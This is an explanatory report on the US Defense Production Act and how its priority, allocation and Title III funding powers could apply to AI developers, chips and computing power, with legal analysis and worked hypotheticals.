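# The Defense Production Act and Artificial Intelligence

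## What is the Defense Production Act, and who can use it?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (the Act, or DPA) is a US federal law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. It lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first, direct where scarce goods go, pay companies to expand production, and require them to hand over information. Presidents have used it for missiles, but also for ventilators and baby formula. A 2023 executive order first applied it to artificial intelligence, using the Act's information power to make AI developers report on their largest models. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use a different power in the Act against Anthropic, one of those developers.

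Congress did not have AI in mind when it wrote the Act. Most of the argument about what the government may do to an AI company under it is therefore about what the Act's fairly old wording covers and which officials may apply it.

### Seven titles in 1950, three today

When the Korean War broke out in June 1950, President Harry Truman told Congress that the country's military and economic preparedness were inseparable, and he asked for powers to secure supplies for both soldiers and civilians. Congress responded with the Defense Production Act, which became law on 8 September 1950. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service study, traces the Act to the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which let the executive branch regulate industry during the Second World War but had largely lapsed after 1945.

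The original act had seven parts, called titles. Title I let the president put defense orders first and allocate materials, and Title II let him requisition property. Title III paid for new productive capacity. Title IV allowed ceilings on prices and wages, Title V dealt with labor disputes, and Title VI controlled consumer and real estate credit. Title VII held the remaining provisions, including the definitions. In a war economy, heavy military orders tend to drive up prices and provoke strikes, and Titles IV through VI gave Truman the means to contain both.

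In 1953, with the war winding down, Congress let the economy-wide controls go. Titles IV and V expired on 30 April and Titles II and VI on 30 June, though Congress did not get round to repealing them formally until 2009. It renewed the rest, which a military that keeps buying equipment in peacetime still has a use for. The surviving titles do the following:

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and perform them ahead of other work, and lets the president steer the distribution of materials, services and facilities.
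- Title III lets the president offer companies loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies so that they produce more of what national defense requires.
- Title VII contains the definitions and a mixed set of further powers, among them the power to obtain information from companies and to sponsor voluntary agreements between them.

Without Title II, a president can no longer use the Act to requisition a factory, and presumably can't use it to requisition a data center or a trained AI model either. Because the 1950 bill dealt with prices and credit, it went to the banking committees of the House and Senate, and their successors still oversee the Act.

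Most of these powers are temporary. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and lately for only months at a time. The current extension is part of a stopgap spending law. President Donald Trump signed that law on 2 September 2026, and it funds the government through 11 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The trade association ASA, in *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, lists the Act among the programs the bill extends for the same period.

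### What counts as national defense

Almost everything in the Act depends on the phrase "national defense". Title I covers contracts that the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Title III covers production essential to national defense, and voluntary agreements have to help provide for it. The definition of the phrase therefore sets the outer limit of the president's powers under the Act, and Congress has broadened that definition several times.

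In 1950, the Act defined "national defense" as the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, and any other department or agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned" with national defense. The present definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2023), is based on the kind of activity rather than on who carries it out. It covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, and "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the federal disaster relief law, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration".

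The amendment notes in the U.S. Code make it possible to follow most of the growth:

| Year | What Congress changed |
|---|---|
| 1953 | Added construction, stockpiling and military assistance to foreign nations |
| 1970 | Added space |
| 1980 | Wrote energy supplies into the Act's statement of policy (energy production now stands in the definition too) |
| 1994 | Added emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act |
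| 2003 | Added the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure |
| 2009 | Added homeland security, and infrastructure assistance to foreign nations |

Presidents have used the Act more broadly than this list might suggest. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee, gives several examples. In April 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors to produce 30,000 ventilators. In 2022 the Biden administration invoked the same title over a nationwide shortage of infant formula. The definition does not list public health emergencies. A pending reform bill would add them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains, but presidents have already been using the Act for this purpose for years. A president may therefore not have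 to wait for Congress to add AI to the list.

### Where AI fits

A *developer* is a company that trains AI models, and a *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, the *model weights*, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or modify the model. *Red-teaming* means testing a model by trying to make it behave dangerously or break its rules. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A training run of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) would take about 3,000 years on a single chip performing 10^15 operations a second, or about twelve days on 100,000 such chips running without interruption. Frontier AI is in this sense an industrial product, with a supply chain of chips, buildings and electricity.

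The Act's definition of national defense does not mention artificial intelligence. To use the Act on an AI developer, a president has to fit the measure into one of the categories that Congress listed, some of which are broader than others.

The Act applies most easily to AI that is part of a military program. If the Pentagon buys a model for its own use, the contract looks much like any other military purchase, and the phrase "any directly related activity" plausibly covers the chips and data centers the model depends on. It is harder to apply the Act to a commercial model that the military has no plans to buy.

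For the Act's purposes, the U.S. Code defines homeland security narrowly, in terms of efforts to prevent terrorist attacks, reduce the country's vulnerability to them, limit their damage and recover from them. This would clearly cover a measure to keep terrorists from getting an AI model's help with a biological weapon, but not one to prevent accidents unrelated to terrorism. However, the definition begins with "includes", so a government lawyer could argue that the list is not exhaustive.

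That lawyer would probably have a stronger argument based on critical infrastructure. The term covers systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have "a debilitating impact on national security", including economic security and public health. An AI-driven attack on the power grid would plainly threaten at least one of these. One can also argue that the largest data centers, or even the models themselves, are becoming critical infrastructure as more of the economy depends on them. But the definition of national defense refers to the *protection and restoration* of infrastructure, which fits guarding a data center or getting it running again after an attack much better than speeding up the training of the next model.

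Electricity for data centers falls under the act's definition of national defense, which explicitly includes energy production. The president may also designate any technology, which could include AI, as a "critical technology" essential to the national defense. This designation is useful mainly under Title III, which allows the government to buy "critical technology items". It does not expand the definition of national defense.

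The definition's wording is unlikely to stop a president who is determined to use the Act on AI, but the government must still choose a justification under it, and some justifications fit some measures badly.

### Who holds the powers

The Act gives its powers to the president, who delegates most of them. The main order delegating them is *Executive Order 13603* (2012), which Barack Obama issued on 16 March and which remains in force with amendments. The law firm Covington, in *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), calls it the government's "longstanding operating manual" for the Act.

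Under the order, one department must determine in writing that a program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense before Title I powers can be used for it. The department responsible for the goods or services in question then has the power to prioritize orders for them or allocate them.

| Department | Programs it can approve as national defense | Goods and services it controls |
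|---|---|---|
| Defense | Military production and construction, military assistance abroad, military use of civil transportation, its own stockpiles, space | Water |
| Energy | Energy production, construction, distribution and use | All forms of energy |
| Homeland Security | All other national defense programs, including civil defense and continuity of government | None |
| Commerce | None | Everything that the order does not assign to another department |
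| Agriculture | None | Food, livestock, farm equipment and fertilizer |
| Health and Human Services | None | Health resources |
| Transportation | None | Civil transportation |

The Pentagon formally controls water and Commerce controls the parts for fighter jets, but Commerce has authorized the Pentagon to use Commerce's priority power, and the Pentagon does so constantly. Chips, servers and computing services fall to Commerce because they are not food, fuel, medicine, transport or water, while the electricity that runs them falls to Energy. The Pentagon can approve a military AI program by itself, but an AI program with no military or energy purpose would need a determination from Homeland Security.

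The Department of Homeland Security does much of its work under the Act through its disaster agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The 2012 order makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the president's adviser on the Act and the coordinator of the other departments' plans. It doesn't name FEMA, but Neenan and Nicastro point to a program determination that the department issued through the agency. FEMA also places its own orders. Levin reports that after the hurricanes of 2017 it issued 515 priority-rated orders and contracts between 25 August and 30 November, in a response that included housing construction and the repair of electrical systems. During the COVID-19 pandemic, FEMA took on a coordinating role and allocated scarce medical supplies, but some members of Congress doubted that it was equipped for the job. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA itself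 acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff. An AI emergency outside the military would probably start with the same department, which would be less familiar with the technology than with medical supplies.

More officials can use the other titles. The head of any agency "engaged in procurement for the national defense" can use Title III, and the order includes the Central Intelligence Agency, NASA and the State Department among these agencies. The Secretary of Defense manages the fund that pays for Title III projects. Agency heads can use most Title VII powers, including the power to subpoena information, to carry out their other duties under the Act.

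Congress requires the president to make some decisions personally. Before the government contracts for purchases or production support under section 303, the main spending provision of Title III, the president must normally determine in writing that the item is essential to national defense and that industry will not supply it in time without help. The 2012 order let agency heads make these determinations, but in 2014 Congress amended the Act to bar the president from delegating them. The Act allows the requirement for a determination to be waived in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall.

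Apart from limits of that kind, a president can rearrange the delegations quickly. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), an order Trump issued on 13 March, let the Secretary of Energy independently use a power, previously held mainly by Commerce, to maximize domestic energy supplies. In June, a memo from Trump let the Defense Secretary organize voluntary agreements with munitions makers, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The March order is about a page long, and a president could reassign much of the authority over chips and computing services in a document no longer than that.

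## How does the government put its orders first, and could it do so with computing power?

Title I of the Act lets the government require a supplier to fill government orders before those of other customers. The supplier still makes its usual product and charges its usual price. The Pentagon relies on this power every day to buy aircraft and ships. It could use the same power to buy chips or rent computing time, although Commerce wrote the detailed rules with factories in mind, and some of them are poorly suited to data centers.

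### Three powers in one sentence

The core of Title I is one long sentence at the start of section 101, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*. That sentence contains three powers that people often treat as one.

*Priority* means that a company must perform a national defense contract before its other contracts. The company may have wanted the work, and the priority power changes only the order in which it performs its contracts.

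*Compelled acceptance* applies to a company that doesn't want the contract. To make sure the government's work gets priority, the president can require "any person he finds to be capable" of performing a contract to accept it.

*Allocation*, which doesn't depend on a contract, lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what conditions, as long as he thinks this is necessary or appropriate for the national defense.

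A company might have a good case against one of these powers but none against another. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's analysis of the Pentagon's threat, treats priority as well established and the other two powers as largely untested. For example, the Pentagon would be using the priority power if it used a developer's model through the same interface as everyone else but required its requests to be answered first when the system was busy. Rozenshtein sees little legal doubt about that use.

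### How a rated order works

Commerce's regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 C.F.R. Part 700), sets out a routine process for giving orders priority and requiring companies to accept them, mostly without involving senior officials. Once Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has approved a program, an agency buying for that program can put a rating on its order.

A *rated order* must carry its rating, a specific delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the order is "certified for national defense use". CustomsMobile, a website that reprints trade regulations, has the full statement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations* sets out two ranks, DO and DX. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. Orders of the same rank have equal priority. The Pentagon keeps DX for a short list of its most urgent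 programs, so nearly all rated orders are DO.

Once an agency has the authority to use a rating, Commerce generally has no further role in its rated orders, according to *Special Priorities Assistance* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Commerce steps in when something goes wrong, such as when a supplier can't fill two rated orders on time.

The supplier must accept or reject the order in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) allowed fifteen working days for a DO order and ten for a DX order, and required reasons for any rejection. In an emergency, the order states its own deadline, which can be much shorter.

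A supplier can't refuse a rated order just because it is inconvenient. It must turn down an order that it can't deliver by the required date, and then offer the earliest date it can manage. It must also turn down an order that would disrupt an earlier one of equal or higher rank. Beyond that, the regulation gives suppliers a few grounds on which they may refuse, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein quotes two of them. The buyer may be unwilling to meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or the order may be for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". (Whether the government can get round the latter and demand a model that a developer doesn't sell is a dispute of its own.)

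Another ground for refusing a rated order gets less attention but could matter a great deal for AI. A supplier may refuse an order for something it makes or acquires only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold. A developer's private training cluster fits this exception fairly well, though Commerce presumably had tools and spare parts in mind.

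After accepting a rated order, the supplier must schedule its operations to deliver on time. If it lacks the spare capacity to do so, it must delay unrated orders, even when those goods are "being processed or ready for delivery", according to the rule in CustomsMobile's *Preferential scheduling*. The Department of Energy's internal order on ratings, *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026), also requires the supplier to comply even if this harms its performance of earlier, unrated orders. The Act gives companies some protection against claims that disappointed customers might then bring.

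The rating also applies down the supply chain. The eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings* requires a company to use rated orders with its own suppliers to get what it needs to fill a rated order. An engine maker with a DO order passes the rating to the firm that casts its turbine blades, and that firm passes it to its metal supplier. Most of these companies never deal with the government directly. The Pentagon and the Department of Health and Human Services told Congress's auditors that companies did not always understand their duty to pass ratings on.

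A company that willfully disobeys an order commits a crime. The U.S. Code's *Defense Production* (2023) sets the maximum penalty at a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on chips, so the prison term its executives could face is the more serious threat. Rozenshtein thinks a developer that wanted to fight an order would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block it.

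### How often the government uses ratings

Rated orders are very common. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Defense Production Act* (2025) that the agencies it examined placed over 2.5 million priority ratings on contracts and orders from fiscal year 2018 to fiscal year 2024, or almost a thousand a day. Typical uses include military aircraft and ships. At this volume, ratings are routine paperwork, and most military suppliers would expect an order to have one.

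The government placed far fewer priority orders during the pandemic, but they drew far more public attention. GAO counted 73 priority-related contracts and orders between March 2020 and September 2021. They supported the manufacture of COVID-19 vaccines and gave priority to the delivery of more than 800 million N95 respirators. Another GAO study, also titled *Defense Production Act*, counted about 181,000 ventilators on priority-rated contracts. The General Motors contract for 30,000 ventilators was only about a sixth of that total.

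These orders are probably a better guide to an AI emergency than the Pentagon's routine purchases, because the buyers were civilian agencies and the goods were suddenly scarce and badly wanted by other customers. The orders also show how quickly the government can extend a rating system built for weapons to a new industry. But a ventilator order is for a known quantity of a standard product, and the factory can return to its other customers once it has delivered. An order for computing power could occupy the same machines for months.

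When most of the Act expired on 30 September 2025, existing rated contracts stayed in force. The law firm Haynes Boone explained in *Defense Production Act Lapse* that agencies could not issue new rated contracts until Congress renewed the Act, though they could arguably still place rated orders under existing ones. If the Act lapses again, a developer that already has a rated contract would presumably keep its place in the queue, while the government could not give its rivals new rated contracts.

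### Allocation

With a rated order, the government is a customer, if a pushy one. With an allocation order, it manages the supply. The eCFR's *Allocation Actions* lists three types of order, and each has a fairly obvious use for computing:

| Type | What Commerce can do | Hypothetical use on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Make a company reserve capacity for rated orders it expects to receive | Cloud companies hold back a fifth of their AI chips for defense agencies |
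| Directive | Make a company take an action or refrain from one, including diverting facilities to another purpose | A developer moves part of a cluster from training a new model to running an existing one for the military |
| Allotment | Cap the quantity of something that may go to a specific use | Only a fixed number of new chips may go into training commercial models |

Directives are the most flexible type. Under the regulation, a directive can require a company to "stop or reduce production of an item" or prohibit the use of selected facilities. On its face, that could cover an order to halt a training run, if the government could show how halting it promotes the national defense.

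Commerce's own rules limit its use of allocation. It may allocate only when priority ratings can't meet defense needs, or when relying on them would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to normal economic activity. It must first draw up a plan covering, among other things, the companies affected, the percentages or quantities involved, the length of the measure and its likely effect on the civilian market. Orders must spread the burden equitably among suppliers and may not make anyone give up "a disproportionate share of the civilian market". Taking most of one developer's chips and none of its competitors' would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

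The statute itself contains a further condition. The president must make two findings before the government can use Title I to control the "general distribution" of a material among civilian buyers:

1. The material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense.
2. The government can't otherwise meet defense requirements without dislocating the normal civilian distribution of the material so badly that it causes "appreciable hardship".

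The hardship condition is confusingly worded. It seems to describe a shortage in which defense purchases would disrupt the civilian market anyway, so that managing the disruption is better than letting it happen. Congress gave the condition its present form in 1953, when it was ending most Korean War controls and wanted to keep the government out of civilian markets except in special cases.

The statute requires the two findings only for control of general distribution in the civilian market. The Pentagon doesn't need them to rate an order for engine parts, and it wouldn't need them to rate an order for a few thousand chips. The Congressional Research Service, in its overview of the pending reform bill, incorrectly describes the findings as necessary for any use of Title I.

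During the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration aluminum, copper and other critical materials between military and civilian production. After that it barely used the power. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who has documented this gap and describes the broad wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". In 2020 Trump found that protective equipment and ventilators met the civilian-market condition, and the Department of Homeland Security restricted exports of some protective equipment under Title I. But Commerce, which controls far more of the economy, issued no allocation order. In February 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the priorities system, reported in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it had not issued one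 "in over a decade".

That changed on 30 July 2026, when Trump signed the finding in the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026). It covers critical minerals that recyclers can recover from waste, such as *black mass*, the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries. Commerce published an allocation order on 6 August, and it took effect on 27 August. For one year, US sellers of black mass and tungsten scrap must allocate all their monthly sales to US buyers. The law firm Pillsbury describes this as Commerce's first allocation order to restrict exports.

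Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), explains that Commerce issued the rule without the usual prior public comment, relying on a provision for "urgent and compelling circumstances". It is now accepting comments until 4 November. Companies can ask for exceptions, for instance if they face exceptional hardship or if they send material abroad for processing and bring it back. Pillsbury adds that customs officers may detain shipments while Commerce reviews them. The order also slightly affects the AI industry, because data centers use large numbers of lithium-ion batteries for backup power and their operators will have fewer ways to dispose of old ones.

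The government went from the president's finding to a binding order on a whole industry in four weeks. The finding is short and mostly repeats the words of the statute. It says that the United States depends heavily on imports of some critical minerals, but it doesn't estimate how much the military needs or how much hardship civilians would otherwise suffer. If a finding with so little detail is enough, a president could quickly write one for advanced chips, since they are scarce and the military wants them.

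The scrap order is still quite different from an order that favors some AI companies over others, because it applies to all US sellers and lets them choose among US buyers. The closest equivalent for chips would be an order requiring chip companies to sell some percentage of their output to American customers.

### Is computing power a material or a service?

The priority power covers "contracts or orders" of every kind except contracts of employment, so it covers a software license or an agreement to rent 10,000 chips for a month. Rozenshtein notes that the government already uses the power regularly for software and IT services.

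The government can allocate only "materials, services, and facilities", so computing power must fit one of these categories to be allocated. Chips and servers are materials, which the Act defines to include components and products. Cloud computing fits the definition of services, which includes any effort needed for the use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item. Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991, before the cloud industry existed. A data center is a building and therefore a facility, and the definition of facilities also includes services relating to a building's use. In most cases the government could choose whichever of the three categories suited it.

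Software is harder to classify. A program that a customer installs looks like a product, but access to an AI model over the internet looks like a service, since the developer runs the model on its own machines and sends back the answers. Model weights might count as "technical information", which the definition of materials mentions, but the government would find it harder to argue that the definition covers weights than that it covers chips.

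The government would have a reason to call cloud computing a service rather than a material. The Act requires extra findings before the government controls the general distribution of a *material* in the civilian market, but it doesn't mention services there. Officials could argue that they may control the general distribution of cloud computing without any finding. A cloud company would reply that the Act defines materials to include services "ancillary to the use" of materials, and that renting out chips is just a way of letting people use them. The company's argument seems stronger when the customer rents bare chips than when the customer buys access to a finished AI model, because much of what the customer pays for in a finished model is the developer's own work. Either way, Commerce's regulation would still require a shortage, a plan and an equitable spread of the burden, unless Commerce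 changed it.

### Hypothetical: the government takes 60,000 chips

The numbers in this example are invented but reasonable for a large training run. A cloud company rents its entire cluster of 100,000 chips to a developer. Each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, which is less than its advertised speed because no run keeps every chip fully busy. The cluster therefore performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, and a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

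Suppose that, just as the run begins, the Pentagon places a rated order with the cloud company for 60,000 of the chips. The developer's order is unrated, so it loses those chips. The remaining 40,000 perform 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run takes 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days.

More generally, if a run would normally take *T* days and the government takes a fraction *f* of the chips throughout, the run takes *T* / (1 − *f*) days. Losing half the chips doubles the time, and losing 90% multiplies it by ten. If the government instead returns the chips after *d* days, before the run ends, the delay is only *f* × *d* days. Taking 60% of the chips for 30 days would delay the run by 18 days, so it would finish after about 47 days.

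This arithmetic assumes that the developer can continue smoothly on fewer chips. In practice, engineers set up a large run for a particular number of machines and would need time to rearrange it. The cloud company might also have idle chips elsewhere, in which case the rules wouldn't require it to take any from the developer. The government would also have to pay for the chips it used. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip per hour, 60,000 chips would cost about $2.9 million a day.

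If the developer owns the cluster and has never rented it out, the own-use ground gives it a reason to refuse. The Pentagon could easily get around this by placing a very large rated order for access to the developer's models, which most developers already sell. The developer would then have to arrange its operations to fill the order on time. Because running a model takes the same kind of chips as training one, a developer with no spare chips would have to take them from its own training run. The government could also seek the cluster directly, either with a rated order, if Commerce has directed that the own-use ground doesn't apply, or with an allocation order.

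### Hypothetical: the government moves one developer ahead

The same rules can speed up a developer. Suppose two rival developers, A and B, have each ordered 100,000 chips from a company that ships 50,000 a month. The company splits its output evenly, so both have their full clusters after four months.

The Pentagon then gives A a rated contract, and A's order for chips gets a DO rating with delivery due in two months. The chip company has to send A everything it makes for those two months, and B gets nothing. A can start its 29-day training run at the beginning of the third month and finish around when B has half its chips. B still receives its last chip after four months, as it would have without the rating. The rating hasn't produced any extra chips, but A is now well ahead. If A keeps getting rated orders, B could wait much longer.

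The rule on passing ratings to suppliers requires A to use the rating when it buys goods or services it needs to fill a rated order, so A may not need a separate government decision to rate its chip purchases. But A can use the rating only for what that order requires, and a company needs specific authority to use a rating to buy production equipment or expand a plant. Chips for a new data center look a lot like production equipment, so an agency would probably have to approve the rating. Agencies can do that. The Department of Energy's order, for example, recognizes a power to authorize others to place rated orders in some circumstances.

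A rating may help one company against another, as long as the contract promotes the national defense. B's best response would be to win a rated contract too, since two DO orders have equal priority. Developers that refuse military work couldn't do this, so their orders would wait behind the rated ones. Ratings also have little force abroad. A US chip designer must reschedule its deliveries to put rated orders first, but the Act doesn't bind the factories in Taiwan that make most of the world's most advanced chips.

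## What can the Act pay for, and has it paid for what AI needs?

A priority rating can get a developer its chips sooner, but only by making another buyer wait. Title III of the Act addresses the shortage itself by helping to pay for more production. Recent presidents have used it for medical supplies, munitions, minerals and, in 2026, coal-fired power plants. Some of that money also helps the AI industry, usually as one of many electricity customers.

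Title III money can go only to what the Act calls domestic sources. The Congressional Research Service describes these as businesses in the United States or Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom. The government couldn't use the money to pay for a new chip factory in Taiwan, for example.

### Loans, purchases and other payments

Under section 301, a government agency can guarantee a private bank's loan to a contractor, a provider of critical infrastructure or anyone else whose production is needed for national defense. If the borrower defaults, the government covers the bank's loss.

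Section 302 lets the government lend money directly. The U.S. Code's *Loans to private business enterprises* allows this only if the borrower can't get the money from private sources on reasonable terms. A leading AI developer that raises billions from investors would struggle to meet that condition, while a small manufacturer of transformer parts might meet it easily.

Section 303 is broader. The U.S. Code lists several things the government can do under it:

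- It can buy an "industrial resource or a critical technology item", or commit to buying one later, on terms that run for up to ten years and may include payment in advance.
- It can pay for "the development of production capabilities", which in practice works much like a grant.
- It can help move emerging technologies from commercial research into defense use, and from government research into commercial use.
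- It can install government-owned equipment in a private factory, and later sell or transfer that equipment to the owner.

A commitment to buy can work even if the government buys very little. Suppose a company would build a transformer factory if it were sure of selling 500 transformers a year. The government promises to buy any of the 500 that nobody else wants, and the company uses that promise to get a bank loan. If power companies buy all 500, the government buys none, although it has to keep the money available in the meantime.

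The provision on emerging technologies seems the most natural basis for paying an AI developer, for example to adapt a commercial model for military use. Under the equipment provision, the government could put its own chips in a developer's data center if the data center counts as an industrial facility.

Section 303 also allows subsidies, but only to keep high-cost producers of raw materials in business or to offset a temporary rise in transport costs that threatens the supply of materials. Neither would be much use to a company that trains models.

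### The conditions, and the waiver that removes them

Each tool has its own conditions, which become stricter once the government's support for a particular shortage passes $50 million.

| Tool | Determination | Above $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee (section 301) | The president or an agency head must determine that certain conditions are met | Written notice to the House and Senate committees that oversee the Act |
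| Loan (section 302) | In a declared national emergency, the president or an agency head must make five findings, including that the borrower will probably repay | Written notice, then a 30-day wait |
| Purchases and other support (section 303) | The president must personally make three findings | Written notice, a 30-day wait and an act of Congress |

Section 303 requires the president to find that the item is essential, that industry won't supply it in time, and that the government's action is the "most cost effective, expedient, and practical" way of meeting the need. Congress added the third finding to section 303 in 2014.

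The $50 million limit applies to each shortage, not each contract, so an agency can't avoid it by splitting a large award into smaller ones, though it might be able to by defining the shortage narrowly. Congress has sometimes raised the limit for a single product, as in 2009, when it allowed up to $85 million for high-purity beryllium metal.

The waiver for national emergencies and severe shortages lets a president skip nearly all of the conditions in section 303. It covers paragraphs (1) to (6) of the section's main subsection, which include the requirements for findings, notice to Congress, a 30-day wait and an act of Congress. The president can declare the emergency without Congress.

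The findings for a loan therefore apply only during a declared emergency, but a president can waive the findings for a purchase during one. The waiver for loans removes only the notice and the waiting period.

The section 303 waiver also covers paragraph (1), which lists what the government may pay for rather than setting a safeguard. The better reading is probably that the waiver lifts the conditions and leaves the president's powers as they are, because the same paragraph gives the president the power to spend. A government lawyer might still argue that waiving it frees the president from the list.

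Even with a waiver, the government needs money from Congress, because Section 303 overrides most other limits in existing law but not the statute that bars officials from committing funds Congress hasn't provided. The government also can't pay more than the market price unless it determines that it couldn't increase the supply more cheaply or that it needs to secure supplies from overseas.

Presidents use the waiver fairly often. Joe Biden invoked it in February 2023 for several supply chains. A pending reform bill would abolish the waiver.

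### Coal, transformers and an oil crisis

On 20 April 2026, Trump signed five determinations under section 303, covering coal, petroleum, natural gas, grid equipment and large-scale energy infrastructure. All five use the waiver, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026).

The coal determination, the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-08* (2026), is typical. Trump makes the three findings in words close to the statute's. He also waives the requirement to make them, citing the national energy emergency he declared fifteen months earlier and stating that action is necessary to avert a severe shortage.

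The findings take up about half a page and are easy for the president to make, but the waiver still matters because it frees the Department of Energy from the $50 million limits.

Trump gives AI as one of his reasons, finding that without enough coal power the country will lack the electricity for military bases, industrial expansion and "emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence". The grid determination, the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), doesn't mention AI, although it covers the transformers, high-voltage lines and circuit breakers that large data centers depend on.

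The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) is the broadest of the five. It covers "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure", from buying and preparing sites to early-stage financing. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, describes it in *Trump's DPA Play* as a catch-all for any other energy project the administration wants to support. A gas plant built to serve a data center would plausibly qualify.

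At first the determinations had no projects or sums attached, according to the construction magazine ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*. The first large awards came on 4 June, when the Department of Energy announced up to $425 million for twelve projects at coal plants and up to $75 million for a terminal in Oakland, California, that will export coal (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity*, 2026).

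Only two of the twelve coal projects receive more than $50 million each. But all twelve together receive more than eight times the limit for a single shortage, so without the waiver the department would normally have had to go back to Congress. The plants' owners are putting in about $825 million, roughly two thirds of the total cost.

The department then offered up to $150 million to expand oil refineries, relying on the April petroleum determination, BIC Magazine reported in *DOE deploys defense funds to resuscitate U.S. refineries*. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran at the end of February, and the war has restricted energy shipments around the world. By the time of the offer, gasoline had averaged more than $4 a gallon for three months.

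On 22 October, less than two weeks before the congressional elections, Trump signed another memorandum. It found petroleum production and refining essential to national defense and made incentives possible for pipelines and fuel storage, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The memorandum overlaps with much of the April petroleum determination, under which he had already waived the limits.

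Fuel experts doubt that the refinery money will lower prices soon. Tom Kloza, an adviser to Gulf Oil, told CBS News in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* that American refineries have "no slack" and take months to bring units back into service. The same problem would arise with AI. Title III can pay for a transformer factory or a chip plant, but neither could be built during a crisis that lasts a few months, so a president would have to use Title I instead.

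### Can the government buy shares?

MP Materials mines rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. In July 2025, the company announced that the Department of Defense would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which would make the department its largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service reports that the company cited section 303 as the legal basis for the purchase in its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

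It isn't clear that section 303 allows the government to take shares in a company in exchange for funding. But the section lets the president "make provision" for developing production capabilities, and it doesn't limit how. A mine can use $400 million to expand whether the money comes as a grant or in exchange for shares, and with shares the taxpayer may get some of it back.

On the other side, section 303 lists what the government may purchase, and a share in a company isn't an industrial resource or a critical technology item in any ordinary sense. Congress wrote a detailed provision allowing the government to own equipment in private factories, but nothing similar about owning part of the company. The Congressional Research Service notes that section 303 doesn't explicitly authorize equity investments, and some members of Congress have asked the administration to explain its legal basis.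 Others have cautiously supported the deal, and the pending reform bill would permit stakes below 15%.

The dispute matters for AI because the argument for buying shares is not specific to mines. If the Department of Defense is right, a president could use the same section to buy shares in a chip company or an AI developer, as long as the company agreed to sell.

### How much money there is

Title III spending comes out of the Defense Production Act Fund. At the end of each fiscal year, the Fund may carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money, not counting what Congress added that year. Anything above that goes back to the Treasury. The cap gives agencies a reason to commit a large appropriation quickly, but it doesn't limit how much they can spend. In March 2020, Congress suspended the cap for two years, along with the rule that large section 303 projects need an act of Congress.

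Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Most of it was for the pandemic:

| Law | Amount |
|---|---|
| American Rescue Plan Act (2021) | $10 billion |
| CARES Act (2020) | $1 billion |
| Budget reconciliation law (2025) | $1 billion |
| Ukraine supplemental (2022) | $600 million |
| Inflation Reduction Act (2022) | $500 million |

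Annual defense spending laws added more. In *Administration Announces $850 Million in Taxpayer Funds for Coal Plants*, the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense gives a much lower total of $4.4 billion for fiscal years 2020 to 2025, perhaps because it leaves out the $10 billion. That is still more than four times the $952 million it counts for the previous ten years.

The 2025 law can't have paid for all of the recent projects, though it is an obvious source of funding for them. The coal, refinery and MP Materials commitments could total $1.05 billion, slightly more than the law provided.

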